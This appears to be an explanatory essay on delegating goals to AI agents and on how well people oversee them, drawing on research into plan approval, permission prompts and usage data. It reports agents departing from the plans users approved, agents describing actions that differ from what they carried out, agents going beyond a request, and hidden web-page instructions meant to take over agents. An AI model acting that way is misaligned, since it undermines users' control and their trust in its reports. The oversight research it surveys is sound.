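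## What changes when the goal is handed over and not only the route

The rule for when checking is worthwhile depends on L, the loss if the plan goes wrong. Drivers never have to give a navigation system this value, because they decide for themselves whether a road is worth the risk. Someone who gives an AI agent a goal also hands over part of the decision about which risks are worth taking, often without noticing.

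Suppose a traveller in London tells an agent, "Get me to my sister's wedding in Lisbon by Saturday noon, cheaply," and the agent can use a browser, a calendar and a payment card. Unlike a route finder, which minimises a quantity that somebody has already defined, the agent has to work out what to minimise, because the request only partly specifies it.

### What the request leaves open

"Cheaply" could mean the lowest fare of all, or the lowest fare on a trip that a sensible wedding guest would take. The traveller may be happy to give up sleep or a direct flight, but not the suitcase with the suit in it. "By Saturday noon" could mean landing by noon or sitting in the church by noon, and it leaves open how much risk of delay is acceptable. Three invented itineraries show how much that matters:

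| Itinerary | Total price | Chance of missing the ceremony |
|---|---|---|
| Friday evening, direct, plus a hotel night | €330 | 1% |
| Saturday morning, direct | €150 | 5% |
| Saturday morning, changing in Madrid | €80 | 15% |

All three arrive before noon if they run on time. Let L be what missing the ceremony would cost the traveller, in euros, and q the chance of missing it. The expected cost of each itinerary is its price plus q × L. Madrid is best if L is below €700, because the direct Saturday flight costs €70 more and lowers the risk by 10 percentage points (70/0.10 = 700). The Friday flight is best if L is above €4,500, because it costs €180 more than the direct Saturday flight and lowers the risk by another 4 points (180/0.04 = 4,500). For a trade fair, Madrid might be sensible. For a sister's wedding, many people would put L well above €4,500, which makes the most expensive itinerary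 the right one even though the request included the word "cheaply".

The agent also has to decide what it may buy without asking. The request clearly covers a ticket, but perhaps not a hotel room, insurance or a refundable fare. The user didn't mention coming home, so a one-way ticket would satisfy the request.

Finally, the agent may have to decide when to drop the goal. If the airline cancels the flight, the only flight with a seat left might cost €900 and land at 3 p.m., too late for the ceremony but in time for the dinner. A driver who meets a closed road decides whether to go on or turn back, but an agent may have to make that choice while the traveller is asleep.

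A single menu option caused similar trouble for the couple in Nevada who chose "shortest path".

### Delegating a plan and delegating an outcome

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone argued in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998) that an agent's autonomy depends on the kind and level of delegation it receives. In their account, A delegates to B when A needs something B can do and includes it in A's own plan. The delegated task consists of an action and its intended result.

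Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* describes two extremes. In closed delegation, the delegator specifies the task completely and the agent only carries it out. "Buy seat 14C on the 7:05 to Lisbon this Saturday" comes close. In open delegation, the delegator gives only a result or a loosely described action, as in the wedding request, and the agent has to work out the rest. Delegation can also leave open whether to act at all, as in "Rebook me if necessary", where the agent has to judge whether rebooking is necessary.

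Open delegation therefore always includes some planning, and often a choice between alternatives. Somebody also has to check whether the task succeeded. A can keep that job, give it to B or a third party, or leave it to nobody, and Falcone and Castelfranchi note that this choice may be implicit. A traveller who sends the request and goes to bed has probably left the checking to the agent without deciding to.

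In these terms, route delegation is open when the driver enters a destination and the system finds the path. But the system then gives the driver the plan as a series of closed instructions, whereas in goal delegation the agent carries out the plan itself.

The traveller could avoid this by specifying everything, but the result would often be worse. Falcone and Castelfranchi note that people leave the steps open when they delegate partly because they don't know enough about the situation to specify them. A traveller who insists on the 7:05 may not know that the baggage handlers are on strike. But the more intelligent and autonomous the agent is, the more likely it is to deliver something other than what the person expected.

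### Who does which part of the work

Early theories ranked automation on a single scale. Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which described the remote control of undersea vehicles, had ten levels. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) argue that automation changes human activity rather than simply replacing it. Their model separates four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it.

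A navigation system does most of the analysis and route selection, some of the information gathering, and none of the driving. An agent with a payment card can gather the information, analyse it, choose a flight and buy the ticket. A traveller could instead let the agent search for and compare flights, then pay for the ticket personally, which would prevent the agent from making an unwanted purchase.

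It would not prevent the agent from misreading the goal, because interpreting the goal is not one of the four functions. An agent with no power to buy anything could still take "cheaply" to mean the lowest fare and leave the Friday flight off its list, so the traveller would make the final choice from the wrong options.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the role left to the user. Applied to the wedding, their five levels might look like this:

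| User's role | How the booking might go |
|---|---|
| Operator | The traveller plans the trip and asks for help with single steps, such as comparing two fares. |
| Collaborator | The traveller edits the plan, does some of the work and can take over the rest at any time. |
| Consultant | The agent leads, but asks how much risk of delay is acceptable. The traveller can request changes. |
| Approver | The agent picks a flight and asks only for a missing password or for permission to pay. |
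| Observer | The agent books everything. The traveller can read a log or switch the agent off. |

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its abilities, so even a very capable agent can stop and consult its user. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts their five levels and calls for stricter controls as autonomy increases.

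For the wedding, the step from consultant to approver matters most. The agent asks a user who acts as a consultant about delays, but it may show an approver only a permission prompt, a request to approve one action before it runs, such as paying €80 for a flight that lands on Saturday at 10:45. With plan approval, the user approves the whole plan before any step runs, so they would at least see the connection in Madrid. But they still might not see the Friday flight, because the agent would have ruled it out before writing the plan.

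Feng and colleagues say that it may be hard for an agent to identify which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Dropping the Friday flight from a list costs no money, so it probably wouldn't trigger a prompt, even though it is the most important decision in this example.

### The driver and the user compared

| | Driver with a navigation system | User of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the world directly? | The driver, through the windscreen | Mostly the agent, through web pages and other tools |
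| Who carries out the step? | The driver | The agent |
| Does success have a fixed test? | Mostly: the car reaches the chosen destination | Only in part: a valid ticket may still be the wrong one |
| Can a step be undone? | Usually, by turning round | A search can, but a non-refundable purchase can't |
| How much time is there to object? | Often only seconds before a turn | As long as the user likes if the agent waits, and very little if it doesn't |

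The second row matters because a driver who follows a bad route has to take part in every step of it, while an agent with permission to pay will buy the ticket even if the traveller is away from the screen.

The first row depends on how much effort the user makes. The driver has to look at the road anyway, but the traveller could read the fare rules on the airline's website only by repeating work that the agent was supposed to save.

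*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats the third and fourth rows as properties of the task. Some tasks can be tested objectively, such as writing software that has to pass a set of checks. Others, such as designing an attractive logo, depend on preference and usually need repeated feedback from a person. The wedding request mixes the two, since anyone can check the arrival time but only the traveller can say what counts as cheap enough.

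The framework also calls for explicit confirmation before steps that can't be undone, such as sending an email or deleting a database. This would give the traveller a chance to stop the payment. But waiting can have irreversible effects too. If the agent finds a good fare at 2 a.m. and waits until breakfast for approval, somebody else may have bought the seat.

The driver isn't always in a better position to catch a mistake. At a confusing junction in the dark, a driver may have only a few seconds to compare an instruction with the road. A traveller who gets the plan on Tuesday for a flight on Friday can think about it for an evening or ask someone else to look at it.

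### Why a misread goal is hard to notice

Suppose the agent picks the flight through Madrid. It searches for flights to Lisbon, removes those that land after noon on Saturday, sorts the rest by price, checks the traveller's name against the passport, and pays €80. Each step follows from the one before, and someone checking them one at a time will find the right city, the right date and the lowest price. But the agent mistakenly treated "by Saturday noon" as a limit on the scheduled arrival time, when the traveller meant that they had to actually be in Lisbon by then.

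A driver can often see that a turn is wrong, for example when there is a railway line where the road should be. When an agent misreads the goal, there may be no such sign, because the agent checks each step against the same misreading it used to plan that step. The traveller may not notice the problem until the first flight is late. Even then, 85 out of 100 travellers on this itinerary would reach the ceremony in time and probably conclude that the agent had done well.

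Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing a task until somebody can verify the result of each part. That should catch many errors in carrying out a plan, such as a booking for the wrong Saturday, but it can miss an error in the goal. The Madrid flight, for example, passes three checks that are easy to verify: it lands before noon, it has the lowest fare, and the name on the booking matches the passport.

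Passing the work to other agents can make this worse. Tomašev and colleagues warn that small misunderstandings can spread along a chain if each agent carries out its instructions without questioning them. The first agent might ask a second one for the cheapest fare from London to Lisbon that lands before noon. The second agent would not know the trip was for a wedding, so it would have no reason to ask about delays.

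Some evidence suggests that people overlook decisions of this kind. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents every day. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions. One had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder, the equivalent of a visible wrong turn. But the participants mostly found the agent's running record of its work too hard to follow, and one said, "I basically trust it."

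The researchers then built a side panel that lists decisions the agent has made without instructions. Sixteen people made a web app or a video with and without the panel. The panel helped them notice choices they had never specified and would otherwise have found only in the finished work. It also increased their mental workload, partly because they had to work out how its suggestions related to what the agent was doing. A user who finds an unwanted choice in a finished web app can ask for another version, but the traveller in the wedding example may be unable to return a ticket the agent has bought.

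### What an agent can do that an older navigation system could not

A navigation system from 2010 could recalculate a route after a missed turn, but it couldn't ask the driver what the trip was for, as an agent can. Suppose an agent considers €500 and €10,000 equally likely values for L. Without asking, its best choice is the Friday flight, with an average expected cost of €382.50. If it asks first, it can book Madrid in one case and the Friday flight in the other, which lowers the average to €292.50. Asking therefore saves an average of €90 and takes the traveller perhaps a minute.

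An agent can also look for problems that aren't in any timetable, such as a strike or a closed motorway to the airport. If the first flight is late, it can rebook the second before the traveller lands. It can explain that it chose Madrid to save €70 and that the connection is only 55 minutes, which gives the traveller a specific reason to object. On the track in the first example, a driver could see the computed time but couldn't learn from the device that the calculation was based on an ordinary road surface.

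These abilities have limits. An agent will ask about the risk of delay only if it recognises that the request leaves it open. Tomašev and colleagues note that language models can be overconfident when they are wrong, and that the reasoning they write does not always match how they reached their answer. An explanation can therefore reassure the traveller even when it is inaccurate.

Checking every step would still defeat the purpose. If the agent opens 40 pages and the traveller spends 30 seconds on each, the check takes 20 minutes, and the traveller might be able to book the flight just as quickly without the agent. Feng and colleagues add that a user's involvement can make the result worse when the material is too complex for the user. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who get too many requests may start approving them without thinking. Calculating what each answer is worth can help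 decide which questions to keep. The question about missing the ceremony is worth €90, but one about an aisle seat may not be worth the interruption.

### How OpenAI states the aim

Developers also have to decide how far an agent should go beyond the words of a request. OpenAI gives its answer in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave and which it revised on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach. A new subsection of the Model Spec covers how a model should use earlier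 conversations, memories and other context to work out what a person wants.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage against two extremes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not anticipate, and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for theirs.

Falcone and Castelfranchi had already described these extremes and some positions between them. For the wedding, literal help would be a one-way ticket at the lowest fare. Overhelp goes beyond the request without changing the plan, for example by also booking the flight home. Critical help reaches the same result by a different plan, perhaps a flight to Porto and a train. In hyper-critical help, the agent serves an interest the person hadn't considered and doesn't fully deliver what they asked for. It might notice that the traveller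 is overdrawn and arrange a video link to the ceremony instead.

The revised Spec appears to rule out the video link unless the traveller agrees to it. The model may point out consequences a person may have overlooked, but it may not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made. The agent could mention the overdraft, or the 15% risk on the Madrid flight, and leave the choice to the traveller. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* takes a similar position on a larger scale. The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own.

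Mowshowitz welcomes the longer discussion of the letter and spirit of instructions, but objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases. The wedding is probably an easy case, because the agent can ask. It becomes harder if the traveller is on a plane without internet and the fare expires in ten minutes, so the agent has to guess or lose the seat.

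The revision also lets users explicitly override the rule that a model should control and communicate its side effects. Mowshowitz regrets this, though it may make little practical difference. A traveller who says "book whatever you need and don't bother me" has a reasonable wish, but also gives up the warning that might have exposed a misread goal. The Spec describes an aim, and Newsroom America reports that OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect it.

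### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

The driving cases show how a planner can produce a harmful plan from incomplete information and how a person can fail to catch it. They are less useful for predicting how often or why this will happen with agents.

Route planners and language models make different errors. A bad route usually comes from errors in the map or in the weights assigned to roads, but a language model can have complete information about every flight and still add up the prices wrongly, leave out the time difference between London and Madrid, or misread the request. Fixing the data would therefore remove much of the danger from GPS routes, but only some of the danger from a language model's plans.

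Other people can also interfere with an agent more directly than with GPS directions. Tomašev and colleagues describe web pages with hidden instructions meant to take control of any agent that reads them. For example, a hotel's page could contain hidden text telling agents to book its most expensive room. Even on the Zoladzes' account, the gangs in Nyanga only waited beside the road and could not change the directions.

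Drivers can also learn from the cars ahead, but an agent's plan may be unique to one person's calendar, budget and family. Thousands of successful bookings by other people show that the agent can buy tickets, but they show very little about whether it has understood this request. There may also be nobody like the resident who reported the Snow Creek bridge, because nobody else will use the plan.

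The consequences also differ. A driver is usually in the car, so they have a strong and immediate reason to watch for danger, and on a dirt track they can feel the car begin to shake. The traveller risks losing some money and missing a wedding, and may reasonably pay less attention. But an agent that deletes a company's files or sends a private document to the wrong person can cause serious harm while its user is in no physical danger and gets no warning.

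## Experiments in which people review AI-generated plans

A user who can't watch an agent work may still be able to catch a bad plan by reading it before the agent starts. Plan approval depends on users doing this, and researchers have begun to test whether people can by showing them plans with known errors.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a TV repair, setting alarms, booking a return flight and planning a trip to Japan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, and acted only in a simulation. It wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into a single action, such as a payment or a search.

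The experiment let about half the participants edit the plan by rewriting, adding, deleting or splitting steps, while the rest had to use it as it was. Separately, about half of all participants approved or changed each action during execution, while the rest only received the result. This produced four groups of 60 to 64 people.

Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers graded the plans from 1 to 5 and counted a participant's trust as calibrated if they trusted a plan graded 5 or distrusted one graded lower. Each plan's score is the fraction of participants whose trust was calibrated. Three of the six original plans were flawed, so if everyone trusted every plan, those three would score 0 and the others 1, for an average of 0.5.

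The participants came close to trusting every plan. The four groups scored between 0.03 and 0.27 on the flawed plans and between 0.75 and 0.97 on the correct ones, with an overall average of 0.50. In the group that left both planning and execution to the agent, an average of 86% trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the correct ones.

But a plan with a low grade can still work, and one with a high grade can fail. The results for that same group show how far the grades and the outcomes differed:

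| Task | Grade of the plan | People who trusted it | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Return flight | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

The measure counts people as wrong for trusting the credit card plan, even though it usually led to the right outcome. Trusting the Japan plan counts as right because the plan was sound, but the trip almost always came out wrong. The agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and nobody could have found that error by reading the plan. People would not score much better if they were judged by results, since trust stayed between 79% and 94% while the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%.

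The currency task shows how a flawed plan can look fine. The request was to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, and the plan put both trades in one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it made only one of the trades. A tutorial had explained this rule, but the plan looked complete to anyone who forgot it. Similarly, to spot the flaw in the route, a driver on the unpaved track would have had to know how the route finder treats a road with no recorded surface.

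### Editing a plan and stepping in later

Participants who could edit the plans made the correct ones worse. The average grade of the three correct plans fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8, depending on the task and group. In the alarm task, 89–95% of results were correct in the groups that couldn't edit the plan, compared with 75–82% in the groups that could.

Editing fixed few of the flawed plans. The average grade of the currency plan rose from 2.0 to about 2.4, and 10–13% of people who could edit it got both trades, compared with none of those who couldn't. The other two flawed plans got slightly worse.

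This happened even though 104 of the 121 people who could edit the plans changed at least one. They deleted steps 394 times but split them only 126 times, although splitting a step was the simplest way to fix the currency plan. One participant said they mostly left the default plans alone because "they looked fine".

The participants were also working towards somebody else's goals. The flight request was for a flight from London to Amsterdam tomorrow morning and a return tomorrow night, but it also mentioned an important meeting next Wednesday. If the meeting was in Amsterdam and tomorrow wasn't Wednesday, the traveller would be home before it began. The plan still got full marks because it matched the request. A real traveller would probably have noticed the problem, but a participant couldn't know what the traveller wanted.

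Stepping in during execution helped most with the trip to Japan. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, 23% of those who approved each action got the right trip, compared with 6% of those who didn't. Those who approved each action could compare a proposed itinerary with the request, but most still ended up with the wrong trip.

Over all six tasks, 54% of results were correct when people left everything to the agent and 56% when they took part in both stages. But those who took part in both stages reported a higher mental workload, and He and colleagues paid them for an extra ten minutes.

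### Errors in a newer model's plans

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans written by GPT-4o, which is newer than GPT-3.5 but no longer current. The plans were for writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing reviews of an app. Three of the five plans contained a planted error: one had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one included irrelevant steps.

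Each plan came with a draft that followed it, including any error. Participants wrote feedback on both the plan and the draft, and the researchers checked whether participants had identified the planted error or, if the plan was sound, had found no error. On average, people judged the flawed plans less accurately than the sound ones.

This agrees with the earlier experiment, but the evidence is weak. People who never object get every sound plan right, so the scoring makes sound plans easier to judge. One of the two sound plans was also for a warm-up task with a source text of only 22 words. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants, their statistical model showed the opposite result, with more accurate answers on the tasks that contained errors.

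Neither experiment shows how well people would review a plan from one of the best models of late 2026. Such a model probably makes fewer mistakes and may flag uncertain parts of its plan. But if its errors are rarer and its plans more polished, people may miss a larger share of the remaining errors, as annotators did when targets were rare.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a large experiment on permission prompts, which cover one action at a time. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and that they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study.

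The testers knew somebody was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving the prompt did not run that command, because only the text had changed. The command was caught by 143 testers, or 13.6%. The detection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

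With so many testers, chance would move the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way. It is less certain that the result applies to real work. The testers used an environment set up for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing harmful could happen. A developer working on a company's live database has more reason to read each prompt. Anthropic was also arguing for automated review, which it was making the default. Automated review blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we can't tell how well they distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones.

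The drop from 17% to 5% looks like complacency, but it may have other causes. Anthropic does not say that it randomly assigned people to see more or fewer prompts before the dangerous one. The testers who had already answered 50 may have been those who clicked through fastest, or they may have been tired. If the drop comes from the number of prompts, reading a prompt late in a session is worth less than a third as much as reading one early, because d in the rule for when checking is worthwhile has fallen from 0.17 to 0.05.

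People do much better in some circumstances. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and errands. One group of 34 had to allow or deny each of its 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, for example by reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

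This group allowed 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the unnecessary ones, so they could clearly tell the difference. Allowing some of the unnecessary actions may not have been a mistake. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many travellers might welcome. Excluding that call, the 40% figure falls to 32%.

So these people blocked about 60% of the actions they could have refused, while the testers caught 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The number of prompts can't explain the whole difference. The wording probably matters too, because Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, whereas the text of a command may not show what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a Python file called "setup.py". The request looks routine,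 but approving it lets whatever code is in the file run.

Attention may also matter. Yan's participants only had to decide, while the testers were in the middle of a coding task. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found complacency when manual work competes with monitoring. The experiments also differed in how often unwanted actions appeared. Seven of the 18 actions in the simulated day were unwanted, whereas each tester saw one planted command among possibly dozens of prompts. Because the two experiments differ in all these ways at once, they can't show which difference matters most.

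Yan also tested whether fewer prompts help. In another group, an automated reviewer approved eight harmless actions, and people reviewed only the other ten, including all seven unnecessary ones. They allowed 46% of the unnecessary actions, slightly more than the people who answered all 18 prompts. Cutting the prompts by almost half therefore didn't make people stricter, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

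### When people can test the result

People usually have to judge a plan or a command by how it looks, but programmers can run the finished code. The main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* tested how well people use that opportunity by having 36 programmers complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Two tasks contained an error that the supplied tests didn't catch, and the instructions warned that those tests covered only basic functions.

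The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such errors, or 39%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 errors they missed. They were almost as confident when they missed an error as when they fixed one, so asking reviewers how sure they are would not identify the bad reviews.

Most of them checked the code. Somebody relied on the supplied tests alone in only six cases, but in another 23 they used a generic check, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work.

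In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a customer's bill but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the code on an ordinary charge would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. To think of that test, a programmer had to suspect that refunds might be a problem.

In 35 of the 71 cases, programmers produced evidence that exposed the error, but in five of these they didn't recognise what it meant. People can therefore miss an error even after finding evidence of it, just as a driver can see an odd road and take it for a shortcut.

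Programming skill seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results suggest that reviewers need knowledge of the subject more than experience with the tool.

Programmers in the experiment may also have relaxed quickly. Some tasks contained an error that the supplied tests did catch. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came in the next task, but only one of 11 when the agent completed one task correctly in between. Those 11 cases come from six people, and some errors were much harder to find than others, so this is more a reason to run a larger experiment than a finding to rely on.

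### Agents that depart from the plan

Even a careful review of a plan does not protect people if the agent then does something else. In the experiment with the six everyday tasks, about a third (235 of 717) of the runs that started with a correct plan ended with a wrong result, mostly because the agent filled in the wrong details or failed to produce a valid action.

To test this directly, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write plans for simulated household chores, website tasks and software repairs. An ordinary agent running on the same model then chose its actions one at a time with the plan in view. The researchers counted a plan as followed if the agent carried out all the steps they could check, in the stated order.

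Agents kept the plan in 12–68% of runs, depending on the model and the kind of task. The figure was below half in ten of the 12 combinations. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for three of the four sets of tasks, but its own table includes the 12%.)

On the household chores, agents kept 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5–21% of those with six or seven. An approved plan may be the poorest guide to what happens when the task is long, which is also when a user would most like to approve it and walk away.

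These percentages are rough because an automatic checker compared the plans with the actions, and it agreed only modestly with two human judges on a sample of household runs (kappa of 0.31 and 0.34). The judges agreed with each other about as little (0.35), so it may often be unclear whether an agent has kept to a plan. The models were also relatively small, with downloadable weights, and the strongest commercial models may do better.

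The test was lenient in that the agent could take extra actions between the planned steps. An agent that carried out every approved step and also bought travel insurance would still have counted as following the plan.

Oota and colleagues also had an AI model grade how good each plan looked. On the household chores, the grades barely correlated with success (no correlation was larger than 0.18 in either direction). Most plans got high grades, so there was little variation to correlate with success. But when most plans look good, a reviewer who approves one for that reason may learn very little about whether the task will succeed.

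Some departures from a plan are sensible. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which coding agents tried to fix bugs. In each run, the agent had a standard plan (find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it, then test the fix), a variation of that plan, or no plan. Given the standard plan, GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. In a few cases, agents fixed a bug only when they had no plan, because the plan had led them to write a faulty test and then work towards the wrong result.

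Overall, though, agents fixed more bugs with the standard plan than without it, and they fixed still more when the software repeated the plan every five steps. Liu and colleagues suggest that the plan loses influence as error messages and file contents pile up after it.

When the researchers changed the order of the steps, one model often went back to the usual order. This could undo the edits a person makes before approving a plan. If the traveller to Lisbon moves "check the baggage rules" ahead of "pay for the ticket", an agent that usually pays first might still pay before checking, even though the traveller had noticed the problem and corrected the plan.

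The user may also miss such a departure from the agent's own account. Before their experiment on when to check, Zhou and colleagues watched people use agents. The most common error was a mismatch between the action the agent described and the one it carried out. Participants often overlooked where things first went wrong because the agent kept working and they expected it to correct itself.

### How this compares with following a navigation system

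Of the 1,053 testers, 86.4% approved the dangerous command. The closest match is the simulator experiment by Kennedy and Bliss, in which 79.5% of drivers made an illegal turn after five correct instructions. In both cases, people had been accepting ordinary instructions or requests, and most then accepted a bad one that looked much like the rest. The similarity of the two percentages means little, since one task involved road signs and the other computer commands.

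A plausible plan can mislead people the way a plausible route can, because both can be clear and specific without showing what the planner left out.

Repetition probably matters in both settings, though neither the driving experiments nor the one with permission prompts isolates its effect. The clearest similarity between all these reviewers and Philip Paxson on the unlit road is that they lacked independent evidence when they had to decide. Participants in the six-task experiment could compare a plan with the written request, which showed whether the plan covered everything but not whether it would work. The programmers were better off because they could run a test, much as a driver can stop and walk ahead to check the road, but like most drivers, they seldom knew which part needed a closer look.

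The participants faced no physical danger. He and colleagues paid a bonus of five pence for getting a plan or a result right. Some drivers failed to check even though their lives were at stake, so low stakes can't be the only reason people accept bad plans. But low stakes may partly explain the very low rates in these experiments, and people spending their own money might read more carefully.

Drivers can also see the road directly, and some agents offer a partial substitute by showing the user each web page as they work on it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested this with websites designed to manipulate people, for example through hidden terms or preselected options. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions, as a driver does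 between the map and the road. This narrowed what they noticed and increased their mental workload.

Even with full attention, participants saw only what the website showed them. The owner of a shopping site can hide a charge from both the agent and its supervisor.

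## How people supervise AI agents in daily use

Participants in the experiments knew they were in a study, and most had nothing of their own at risk. Companies that run AI agents have records of ordinary work, where people's own files and deadlines are at stake. These records show what users approved and when they interrupted the agent, but not whether they were paying attention.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

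Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people used Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026. By default, the agent asked for permission before each action, but users could turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned it on in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Users who turn off the prompts can still interrupt the agent while it works. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

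The rise in auto-approval could come from complacency, with people checking less after many sessions without trouble. Anthropic favours another explanation, that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. In this view, beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

The two trends together seem to favour Anthropic's explanation, since people who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt more. But the published averages don't show whether the interruptions happened in the auto-approved sessions. Suppose 40% of experienced users' turns are auto-approved. Two invented patterns of behaviour give the same overall rate:

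| Share of turns interrupted | If people watch auto-approved work | If people stop watching it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-approved turns (40%) | 15% | 3% |
| Other turns (60%) | 5% | 13% |
| All turns | 9% | 9% |

The comparison between beginners and experienced users may also reflect differences other than experience. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from the typical beginner from the start. They may also take on harder tasks, which Anthropic notes would naturally need more human input.

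Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Claude itself sorted these reasons, and the company could not check its sorting by reading the conversations.

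Short turns are also easier to watch than long ones, and few people are likely to watch a screen throughout the longest turns. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January.

Better data could show which of the two explanations is right. Anthropic could compare the same person's interruptions in auto-approved and other sessions, and record whether each one came before or after damage. A stronger test would be to insert a harmless but clearly wrong action into volunteers' sessions and count how many stopped it in time. If experienced users with auto-approval did at least as well as people who approve every step, Anthropic's explanation would look right. The company's experiment with 1,053 testers doesn't test this, because it put the dangerous command in a permission prompt.

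### What developers say they do

Researchers can ask people directly how closely they watch an agent, although people may not describe their own habits accurately. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, but 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

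The developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% stepped in because of a risky command. So people notice some misread goals while an agent is working, though a survey can't measure how many they missed.

These answers fit Anthropic's explanation, but the same people could also be growing careless. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that developers who watch and interrupt may review permission prompts less closely, and that attention may fall as the number of prompts in a session grows. They leave both hypotheses for later studies to test.

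Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Because the survey was taken at one time, it doesn't show whether developers who approve more freely run into more problems or whether people learn about the risks without changing their habits.

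How much freedom people gave their agents also depended more on the person than on the kind of work. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2%. By the rule for when checking is worthwhile, the risk of the task should matter a great deal. But these categories may not capture much of the difference in risk, because "testing" can mean trying out a hobby project or the software for a medical device.

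Other answers suggest that people do consider the risk of individual actions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 77% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra powers, and 64% at unexpected requests. The rule recommends this kind of selective checking.

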